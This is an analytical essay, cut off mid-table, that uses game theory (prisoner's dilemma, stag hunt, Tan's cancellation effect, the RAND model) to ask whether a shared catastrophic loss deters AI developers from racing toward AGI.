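# Does the lack of a shared deterrent against catastrophe keep AI developers racing?

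## The argument and the game theory it uses

In an AI race, several developers compete to build the most capable AI systems first, and give up some safety for speed. Most writers take the prize to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The leading AI companies openly say they are trying to build AGI, and the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Yet in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

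One common explanation for this combination is that AI developers lack a shared deterrent, meaning a large expected loss from further development that they all recognise and that changes what each one chooses. Nuclear powers hold back from attacking each other because an attack would lead to their own destruction. On this account, AI developers face nothing comparable, so competition pushes each to go as fast as it can.

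### The argument in premises

A developer races when it develops at the greatest speed available to it. It paces when it advances capabilities no faster than safety work advances. In those terms the argument runs:

1. Being ahead pays. The developer that gets there first gains more than the one that comes second.
2. Slowing alone forfeits the lead. A developer that paces while its rival races will probably come second.
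3. No loss large enough to offset this attaches to racing.
4. So each developer races, whatever it expects the others to do.

People differ widely in how much they read into premise 1. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) list the gains from winning as influence over standards, access to new markets, and strategic and military leverage. Advocates of racing usually make the stronger claim that AGI would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take control over everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct that case from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it confers such an advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets it, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They question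 whether AGI would confer that advantage and whether a rival is racing or soon will be. If winning brings only a few years of commercial advantage, premise 1 still holds, but a much smaller loss would offset the gain.

Premise 2 is close to common sense, though Abraham and colleagues say it could fail if haste caused minor accidents and the public backlash stalled the developer that hurried. The premise also explains why a chief executive who favours a slowdown, as several did in 2026, may still not slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead.

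Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and rejects a blunt popular version of it: "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." The word "attaches" in the premise matters because a loss discourages a developer from racing only to the extent that the developer's own racing makes the loss larger or more likely. Losses it would suffer anyway, however terrible, don't affect the choice.

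### Payoffs, equilibria and two kinds of dilemma

Testing the argument requires some game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The scientific background to the economics Nobel Prize (2005) defines a game by a list of players, a set of strategies for each, and a rule that gives every player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A payoff is the value a player puts on an outcome, counting gains, losses and their probabilities.

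The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example about swapping caps. Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose has a red cap but prefers blue. Each would most like to have both caps and least like to have none, and each must decide whether to give their cap to the other. If Rose gives hers up, Bill ends up with two caps by keeping his and one by giving it up. If she keeps hers, he ends up with one cap by keeping his and none by giving it up. Rose faces the same choice, so keeping the cap is a dominant strategy for both, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the other person does. Both therefore keep their caps, even though they would both prefer to swap.

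An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, borrows an illustration from David Hume in which two men sit in a boat that moves only if both of them row. Both men rowing is an equilibrium, because neither gains by stopping. It is also an equilibrium for neither to row, because a man who started rowing alone wouldn't move the boat.

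The caps are an example of a prisoner's dilemma. In the better-known story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, the prosecutor convicts both but arranges early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences. Confessing is the dominant strategy, meaning that each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this structure at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. Let T be the payoff to a suspect who confesses alone, R the payoff to each when both stay silent, P the payoff to each when both confess, and S the payoff to a suspect who stays silent alone. The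 game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a game between two developers. A developer gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do, and 0 if it alone holds back. Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2, when both could have had 3. Better information about the rival or warmer relations with it would not change this result.

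The stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, looks similar but works differently. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone or join the other in hunting a stag. With Skyrms's payoffs, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, hunting the stag together is worth 4 to each, and hunting it alone is worth 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter who puts probability *q* on the other hunting stag expects 4*q* from the stag, so the stag is the better choice only when *q* is above three quarters. A hunter gains nothing by abandoning a reliable partner, but two sensible hunters can still end up with hares because each doubts the other.

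A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when it is repeated. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and supposes that there is a 0.6 probability of another round after each one. One strategy is to always defect, which corresponds to always racing. The second is to cooperate until the other player defects, and then defect for good. Two players who both follow this conditional strategy expect 7.5 each. A permanent defector who meets one of them expects 7, with 4 from the first round and 3 from all later rounds. Against a permanent defector, however, defecting brings 5 and the conditional strategy only 4. The choice between the two strategies is therefore a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. AI developers also choose their speed repeatedly, so a single, final choice may not describe them well.

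The main crux of the subject is probably which of the two games developers are in. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that competition between states over superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. If so, step 4 of the argument is wrong as it stands, because racing is best only for a developer that expects its rival to race. The problem is then that developers lack assurance about each other. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, assurance is useless and somebody has to change the payoffs. Bruns (2018) describes in general how switching the ranking of some outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and how further switches turn the stag hunt into a game with no conflict.

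### Danger, belief and penalty

"Deterrent" can mean a real danger, a shared belief in that danger, or a penalty that someone imposes. Premise 3 can be true under one of these meanings and false under another.

A danger is a fact about the technology, namely how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. It doesn't change developers' behavior unless they suspect it. If AGI were almost certain to destroy its makers and none of them suspected it, they would race just as they would for a harmless prize.

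A developer's payoffs depend on what it believes about the risk, so a mistaken belief deters it as well as a correct one. But private belief may not be enough to restrain rivals, because a developer that fears disaster but thinks its rival doesn't will expect the rival to race. Game theorists therefore look for common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until developers have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. This is close to saying that developers lack a shared deterrent because they lack a common belief. The heads of rival companies signed the 2023 extinction statement together, which is some evidence against this view. But we can't tell from a signature how likely the signer thinks extinction is, or how the signer weighs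 that risk against the gain from winning.

Somebody has to impose a penalty, whether it is a fine, a sanction, or sabotage by a rival state. A penalty can deter even a developer that thinks there is no danger, but it also brings problems that a natural danger doesn't have. Schelling (1960) observed of nuclear strategy, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, that a threat must be credible. Its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt the party that makes it. Schelling added that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare an adversary who complies.

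### Why it matters who bears the loss

An AI disaster carries no such promise, because it would harm the developer that paced as well as the one that raced. This harm is a shared loss, which falls on every developer no matter who caused the disaster. It differs from a private penalty, which falls only on the developer that races or deploys unsafely.

Economists use the term externality for harm that one party's choice does to others and that the chooser leaves out of account. On a common pasture, each farmer gains by letting a cow graze, but once too many do so the land is useless to all of them. The usual worry about externalities is that the party doing the damage doesn't feel it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points out that a catastrophe from AGI is different because the developer feels it too. That may not solve the problem, as the numbers from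 the prisoner's dilemma above show. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend them only as a ranking, but treating them as quantities makes the effect of a loss easy to follow. We can compare a private penalty of 3 with a shared loss of 3, assuming that a single racer is enough to cause the whole shared loss.

| One developer's payoff | Both pace | It races alone | It paces alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
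| No loss | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared loss of 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Private penalty of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With the shared loss, a developer whose rival paces gets 3 by pacing and 1 by racing, so it does better to pace. If the rival races, the disaster happens either way, and the developer gets −3 by pacing and −1 by racing, so it does better to race. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with two equilibria, mutual pacing and mutual racing. With the private penalty, a developer whose rival races gets 0 by pacing and −1 by racing, so pacing becomes the dominant strategy.

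Any shared loss above 1 turns the game into a stag hunt, and raising the loss to 3,000 leaves it a stag hunt. If the rival races, the developer suffers the shared loss whether it races or paces, so racing still leaves it 2 better off. A private penalty above 2 is enough to make pacing dominant. This result assumes that one racer brings the entire loss. Abraham and colleagues assume this too, but note that the game would change if two racers made catastrophe more likely than one. Part of the loss would then depend on the developer's own choice and would deter it from racing much as a private penalty does.

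A penalty that falls separately on each developer that races is also a shared deterrent if all of them expect it. In this small example, it is more effective than a disaster that hits every developer.

### Where the models come from, and who the players are

The idea that competition makes people rush is much older than worries about AI. Economists developed it by studying patents, where the first inventor takes most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) found that competition for a patent doesn't always lead to a race. Because research costs money, a firm that is even slightly behind can decide to drop out if it has no way to overtake the leader. Firms compete hard when the follower has a chance of jumping ahead, for instance because the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay.

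A related literature studies preemption, which means acting early only to stop a rival from acting first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that two firms can both wait, and both benefit, if the gain from preemption is small enough. Premise 1 therefore has to be that being first brings a large advantage. None of these early models included a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh say their own model differs from the patent-race models in that research creates a danger common to all the firms.

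The argument also draws on the study of nuclear strategy. Schelling argued that pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, is a special case that would arise only in a war of extermination. Rivals nearly always share an interest in avoiding outcomes that are terrible for both. "Winning" then means doing well by one's own values, which a player can do through bargaining, accommodation and mutual restraint. Schelling later shared a Nobel Prize with the mathematician Robert Aumann, partly for showing that many familiar situations mix common and conflicting interests. Bitter competition between two AI developers therefore doesn't establish that each must race, because they may also have a disaster to avoid together. Schelling cautioned that such reasoning assumes players who calculate their advantage consistently, and that we can only judge afterwards whether the result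 is a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature.

In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied these ideas to AI in what *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes as the first formal model of the race to the bottom on safety. Most models that directly address the deterrent argument date from 2025 and 2026.

The papers differ on who the players are. Abraham and colleagues model two countries, with the United States and China in mind, and assume that governments steer their companies. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is also about the race between states. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms, and add that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Tan's players can be either firms or states. The same mathematics can describe both, since a player is only a set of strategies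 and payoffs, but their payoffs may differ greatly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, whereas a government might also count the lives of its citizens. A government can also fine a firm or shut it down, but any penalty on a state has to come from other states, which raises the problems with credible threats that Schelling described.

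## How large the shared loss must be: a game with two developers

In the table above, one racer makes the disaster certain, and a second makes it no worse. In reality, disaster would not be certain, and two hurried developers may be more dangerous than one. The example below allows for both, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of the real risk.

### A worked example

Two firms compete for a prize worth 10, and each either paces or races. If both pace, there is no risk of disaster and each gets 5. If there is no disaster, a firm that races alone gets 9 and its rival gets 1, while two firms that both race get 5 each. The probability of disaster is 0.10 if one firm races and 0.15 if both do. A disaster destroys the prize, and each firm loses a further amount *L*, whoever caused it.

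A lone racer therefore has a 0.9 chance of getting 9 and a 0.1 chance of losing *L*. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1*L*, or 8.1 − 0.1*L*. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs.

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 5 | 0.9 − 0.1*L* |
| It races | 8.1 − 0.1*L* | 4.25 − 0.15*L* |

If the rival paces, racing is better than pacing only when *L* is below 31. If the rival races, racing is better as long as *L* is below 67. So there are three ranges:

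- Below 31, racing is dominant. Both firms would still prefer mutual pacing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 31 and 67, each firm does best by matching its rival. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 67, pacing is dominant, and the shared loss is enough to stop the race without any penalty or agreement.

Each cutoff is the amount racing adds to a firm's expected share of the prize, divided by the amount it adds to the probability of disaster. Against a pacing rival, that is 3.1 divided by 0.10, or 31. Against a racing rival, it is 3.35 divided by 0.05, or 67. The gain is about the same in both cases, but racing adds only half as much risk when the rival is already racing.

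A loss of 31 is about three times the whole prize, which is more than most companies have to lose. Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose only future profits, so for them *L* would be zero and racing would be dominant by a wide margin. *L* is much larger for a government, or for a chief executive who counts their own death as part of the loss.

Between the cutoffs, the larger *L* is, the less confident a firm needs to be that its rival will pace for pacing to be the better choice. At a loss of 40, a firm should pace only if it thinks the rival is more than 60 percent likely to pace. At 50 the figure falls to 31 percent, and at 60 to 11 percent.

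### What the second racer adds

Now suppose that the probability of disaster is 0.10 whether one firm races or both do. A firm whose rival races expects 0.9 − 0.1*L* from pacing and 4.5 − 0.1*L* from racing. *L* cancels out when the two are compared, as the shared loss did in the earlier table, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large the loss is. Tan finds a similar cancellation in a more complex model.

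The table shows how the upper cutoff depends on the risk when both race, with the risk from a lone racer held at 0.10.

| Probability of disaster if both race | Loss above which mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 31 |
| 0.15 | 67 |
| 0.12 | 175 |
| 0.11 | 355 |
| 0.10 | No such loss |

The cutoff depends on how much the second racer adds to the risk, and hardly at all on the total.

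Even so, a very large shared loss has some effect when a second racer adds nothing to the risk. With both probabilities at 0.10 and a loss of 40, a firm needs to be 80 percent confident that its rival will pace before it will pace too. The required confidence falls to 34 percent at a loss of 100 and to less than 4 percent at 1,000. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium at a loss of 1,000, but a firm would race only if it were nearly certain that its rival was racing.

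At 0.20, each racer adds the same risk and the two cutoffs meet, so the stag hunt disappears. If the second racer adds more risk than the first, there is a range in which each firm wants to race only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

How much risk a second developer adds depends on how a disaster would happen. If each developer's system had an independent 0.10 probability of escaping control, the combined risk would be 0.19 and the upper cutoff would be 35. If only the first AGI matters, perhaps because it prevents any others, a second racer may add very little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this as an objection to their own case against racing, since a rival that is racing creates most of the danger whatever one does. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes the rival less likely to. They take no position on what to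 do about a rival that is certain to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models a case in between, in which the risk depends only on whether the winner raced or paused. The winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. When two states are equally capable and technological uncertainty is set to a moderate level, a state that races while the other pauses wins about 68 percent of the time. The risk of catastrophe is therefore about 10 percent if one state races and 15 percent if both do, almost the same as in the example above.

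If the winner takes everything, racing is dominant under the paper's formulas when the loss from a catastrophe is less than about 0.76 times the prize, and pausing is dominant when the loss is more than about 2.16 times the prize. These cutoffs are higher in the two-firm example, at 3.1 and 6.7, mainly because a firm that races alone gets 90 percent of the prize, which makes speed worth more. Halving the uncertainty in the paper's model lets a lone racer win about 82 percent of the time and raises the model's cutoffs to about 1.6 and 8.9.

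The paper bases its 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, which covered more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. But those answers are about the overall danger, and the game needs the danger that racing adds compared with pausing. If some of the danger would remain after a pause, racing adds less than 15 percentage points and the cutoffs are higher.

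### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues use letters in place of the example's numbers. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline strategy, roughly what this report calls pacing, or an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the country on the baseline develops it with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*.

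| One country's expected payoff | Rival on baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerated | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival stays on the baseline, which is the increase in its chance of being first times the advantage of being first. When the left side is smaller than *c*, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. It is then an equilibrium for both countries to stay on the baseline, and also for both to accelerate.

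Since *x* can't be below zero, the left side can't exceed half of *A* − *B*. A shared loss above half the gap between first and second place therefore rules out the prisoner's dilemma, however much speed helps. If we read *c* as the probability of a catastrophe times the damage, then at a 10 percent risk, damage greater than five times that gap would be enough to rule it out.

However, no value of *c* makes the baseline dominant. In the right-hand column, *c* appears in both rows and cancels, just as *L* does when both probabilities are 0.10. Abraham and colleagues say a chicken game would need unrealistic conditions, such as the cautious country being more likely to come first. But their claim depends on *c* being the same for one racer as for two. If a second racer adds enough risk, a chicken game can arise without such a condition.

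The report's policy reading covers both games, although its title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma. If the United States and China both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, both will accelerate. If both judge that the risks are greater, cooperation can serve each country's interest, as it did with nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention, but they would still need ways to share information and verify what the other was doing. Under the formula, making speed matter less for who comes first or narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs could also get them out of the prisoner's dilemma.

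A second version of the model lets the countries earn money along the way. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect an interim return. Let *C* be each country's return when both stay on the baseline, and *F* the return to one that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual baseline is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

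Suppose the bracket equals 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. *C* must then exceed *F* by only 0.11 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, but by 9 if the chance is 90 percent. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI seems far away. The condition is still hard to meet, because *C* exceeds *F* only if a country earns more when both are cautious than when it alone hurries. A country with better AI products than its rival would normally expect the opposite.

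The requirement is weaker if countries can respond to each other. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the conditional strategy from the repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain restraint as long as the countries earn more when both are cautious than when both hurry. This condition is more plausible because a race costs both sides money. The strategy works only if each country can detect when the other speeds up.

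### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that people model the race with the wrong game. It starts with nuclear weapons and treats building them and using them as separate games. Suppose building costs 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. A lone builder gets 1, two builders get −1 each, and a country that abstains alone gets −2. Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

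Using nuclear weapons is a different game from building them if each side can retaliate. In the essay's illustration, both sides get 0 if neither strikes. A side that strikes alone gets −2 because the other retaliates. If the rival strikes, a side gets −4 by striking too and −5 by refraining, since its strike may destroy some of the rival's weapons. Each side prefers peace if it expects peace, so the game is a stag hunt. According to the essay, building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can be more like using nuclear weapons than building them.

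In its model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth *W*, and losing to a rival's controlled AI is worth −*W*. The winner loses control with probability *r*, and the resulting doom is worth −*D* to each side. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses of *W* cancel on average, leaving each side with an expected loss of *rD*.

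| One side's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −(1 − *r*)*W* − *rD* |
| It builds | (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD* | −*rD* |

If the rival builds, building is always better than pausing, by (1 − *r*)*W*. If the rival pauses, building is better only if (1 − *r*)*W* is greater than *rD*. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *r* rises above *W*/(*W* + *D*).

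This answers Hunter Ash's argument, quoted in the essay, that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives a cutoff of 50 percent only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is 9 times as bad, the cutoff is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 percent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero".

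So the claim that the race is a stag hunt depends on a ratio as well as a probability. The essay treats nine as a low value for the ratio, but standard economic assumptions don't always give one that high. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much extinction risk a planner should accept in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. The main case uses an annual risk of 1 percent, a number Jones made up for illustration. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing levels off as people get richer, the acceptable chance of extinction falls to 4 percent, or to 2 percent if it levels off faster.

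Jones's planner decides how long to continue, while the players in the essay make an all-or-nothing choice. If we treat a 55-fold rise in consumption as the prize in the essay's formula, Jones's three assumptions make extinction about 1.5, 6 and 12 times as bad as the prize is good. The cutoffs for the risk are then about 40, 14 and 8 percent, so someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would be in a stag hunt only under the third assumption.

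Longer lives can push the cutoff much higher. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. They can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and could expect about 1,400 if it lowered their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then give them a longer life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. The essay's formula gives the same cutoff if *W* is the 1,360 extra years and *D* is the 40 years at stake. The players would then be in a prisoner's dilemma at nearly any believable level of risk.

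But this is a poor reason to race. Rejuvenation medicine might reach people whoever developed it, in which case the extra years are a reason for somebody to build superintelligence, not a reason to beat a rival. If everyone would benefit, the players might prefer mutual building to a permanent pause, and then there is no dilemma. Bostrom also compares launch times and finds that when the initial risk is high and safety research is making progress, it is often best to wait, typically for less than ten years. A temporary pause gives up only the benefits of the years spent waiting, so the prize for refusing one is much smaller than 1,360 years of life.

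Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid the prisoner's dilemma differently, by questioning how much the winner gains. They first lower the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers. That alone doesn't remove the incentive to race, since a lone racer still gets 4, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. They then lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because winning may not bring control over everyone else. Racing now brings no gain against a rival that holds back, so they conclude that it is no longer dominant. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The lone racer's payoff would have to fall below 3 to give either side a positive reason to hold back.

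Katzke and Futerman derive a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, from assumptions about how states value survival. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. These results don't really contradict Abraham and colleagues, whose model contains both games. They disagree mostly about the numbers. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that going fast is clearly in a developer's own interest.

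Even in a stag hunt, getting both sides to pause is harder than the essay's title might suggest. The essay accepts that verification and assurance would be the hard part, and its payoffs can be used to calculate how confident each side must be. At a 10 percent risk, with doom 10 times as bad as winning is good, a side should pause only if it is at least 90 percent confident that its rival will pause. If doom is 18 times as bad, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The essay is right that the harm from losing doesn't affect which game the players are in, but it does affect how much trust they need. With doom still 18 times as bad, the threshold would rise to 75 percent if losing were five times as bad as winning is good. Ash's fear of losing to a rival that builds in secret is therefore still a serious obstacle to an agreement.

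Much of this difficulty comes from the essay's assumption that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence can stop any that come later. A comment under the essay points out that pausing can become dominant if the loser's AI could also cause doom. Suppose each project independently has a 10 percent chance of causing doom. Pausing is then better against a rival that pauses if doom is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good, and better against a rival that builds if doom is more than 10 times as bad. The game is a stag hunt only between 9 and 10. Above 10, neither side needs to trust the other, because pausing is better whatever the rival does.

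## When a disaster that hits everyone fails to deter

In the games above, a large enough shared loss at least makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Tan concludes, more bleakly, that the size of the loss has no effect on the point at which rivals deploy AGI. A worse disaster only adds to the situations in which they deploy it despite expecting to lose by doing so.

### How the loss cancels

In Tan's model, two developers each decide when to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying early corresponds to racing, while waiting roughly corresponds to pacing because it leaves more time for safety research.

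Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the investment that the leader pays to deploy it, π the probability that it is safe, and *S* the follower's share of the prize. If the AGI is unsafe, each developer loses *D*, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term (1 − π)*D* is in both lines, so it drops out when we set them equal. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* = *I*, which gives

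preemption threshold = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

When *V* is above this threshold, each developer would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the disappearance of *D* the "cancellation effect". The shared loss dropped out of the RAND model in the same way once the rival had accelerated.

Leading can be better than following and still be a bad deal. The leader's own expected payoff is positive only when *V* is above a second value,

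survival threshold = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

This threshold does depend on *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In it, a developer would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying. The table uses an investment of 10, a 0.8 probability of safe deployment and no prize for second place.

| Loss to each developer (*D*) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Width of the suicide region |
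|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

(Tan's paper subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, which would make the width negative, but the conclusion that the region grows with *D* is right.)

Suppose AGI is worth 20. If *D* is 100, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. If *D* is 1,000, they expect −194 and −200. Leading is better by 6 in both cases, so a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy will try to deploy first.

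Tan also calculates when a planner who cared about both developers would deploy. The planner counts the disaster twice, once for each developer, and so waits until *V* reaches 62.5 when *D* is 100, or 512.5 when *D* is 1,000. Even a developer that refused to deploy at an expected loss to itself would therefore deploy earlier than is best for the two developers together.

### When leading and following carry different risks

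The loss cancels because Tan's basic model gives AGI the same chance of being safe whoever deploys it. Many developers don't believe that. If a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival, then in a winner-takes-all race it prefers leading to following by

π_self *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". A developer that considers itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger as *D* grows, so such a developer may hurry more the more it fears a disaster. Suppose it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.75. Its preemption threshold is then 6.25 when *D* is 100 and zero when *D* is 200. Above 200, it would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, to stop its rival from doing so.

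Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of AI companies. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Musk has presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman has described AGI led by a democratic United States as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Someone who wanted to race for other reasons would also have reason to say these things, so the statements are weak evidence of motive. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

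Under the same formula, the loss can also deter, because *D* is multiplied by the difference between the two risks and cancels only if that difference is exactly zero. Suppose competition itself adds risk, because a developer that drops out allows its rival to slow down and test more. If contesting the lead lowers the chance of a safe deployment by only five percentage points, from 0.85 to 0.80, the developer's preemption threshold rises to 18.75 when *D* is 100 and to 75 when *D* is 1,000.

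So Tan's result depends on the explicit assumption that a player's decision to wait does not affect the likelihood of catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, by contrast, a state that pauses lowers the overall risk, so both states pause if the loss would be large enough. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether a rival would use the extra time for safety, and there is little evidence on this.

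### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Tan uses the cancellation effect to explain why nuclear deterrence won't carry over to AGI. In the nuclear version of the model, π is the probability that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons before it can retaliate. The side that strikes expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the side that holds back gets about zero, because nothing happens. Setting these equal gives a threshold for striking of

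(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

The threshold still includes *D*, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The threshold also rises steeply as retaliation becomes more certain. When *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the threshold is 37.5 if the strike has an 80 percent chance of success and 2,100 if it has a 5 percent chance.

Tan gives a version of the argument for a policy audience in *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, and says that mutually assured destruction has become "merely a baseline condition" of the AGI race. Nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but states will take such risks if the alternative is certain defeat and the loss of their sovereignty. The formal model has no separate penalty for defeat, since the follower only misses out on the prize. Adding one would lower the preemption threshold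 further, by an amount that doesn't depend on *D*.

However, the comparison relies on different assumptions about the rival: Tan assumes that a state that holds back faces a rival that also holds back, while a developer that waits faces a rival that deploys. That is the only reason the nuclear threshold differs from the preemption threshold. The nuclear threshold is the same expression as the survival threshold for a winner-takes-all AGI race. Swapping the assumptions reverses the results. A developer whose rival will wait avoids the loss by waiting, but a state that expects an attack whatever it does can't, and in the nuclear example from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* such a state does better by striking.

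The two cases still differ in why each side can expect restraint from the other. A state whose weapons can survive an attack can punish the attacker afterwards, so its rival has a strong reason not to start. It can also risk waiting when it isn't sure of its rival's intentions. In Tan's account, the follower can't retaliate because a leader with a safe AGI dominates it completely. Only a developer's own fear of a disaster holds it back.

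### If the rival would wait

That fear can be enough to make deterrence fail. In the earlier example, an AGI is worth 20 and the loss is 100. We also assume that if both developers try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and the one that isn't first stops before paying for the investment.

| One developer's expected payoff | Rival waits | Rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −20 |
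| It tries to deploy | −14 | −17 |

This game is a stag hunt, in which mutual deployment and mutual waiting are both equilibria. Tan's argument covers the right-hand column, where the other developer deploys and deploying is better by 3. In the left-hand column, the other developer waits and waiting is better by 14. Mutual waiting is an equilibrium throughout the suicide region, because below the survival threshold a developer that deploys alone gets a negative payoff, while waiting would give it zero.

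Tan's three thresholds in fact divide the possible values of AGI into four different games.

| The game at a given value of AGI | Range if *D* is 100 | Range if *D* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting is dominant | Below 12.5 | Below 12.5 |
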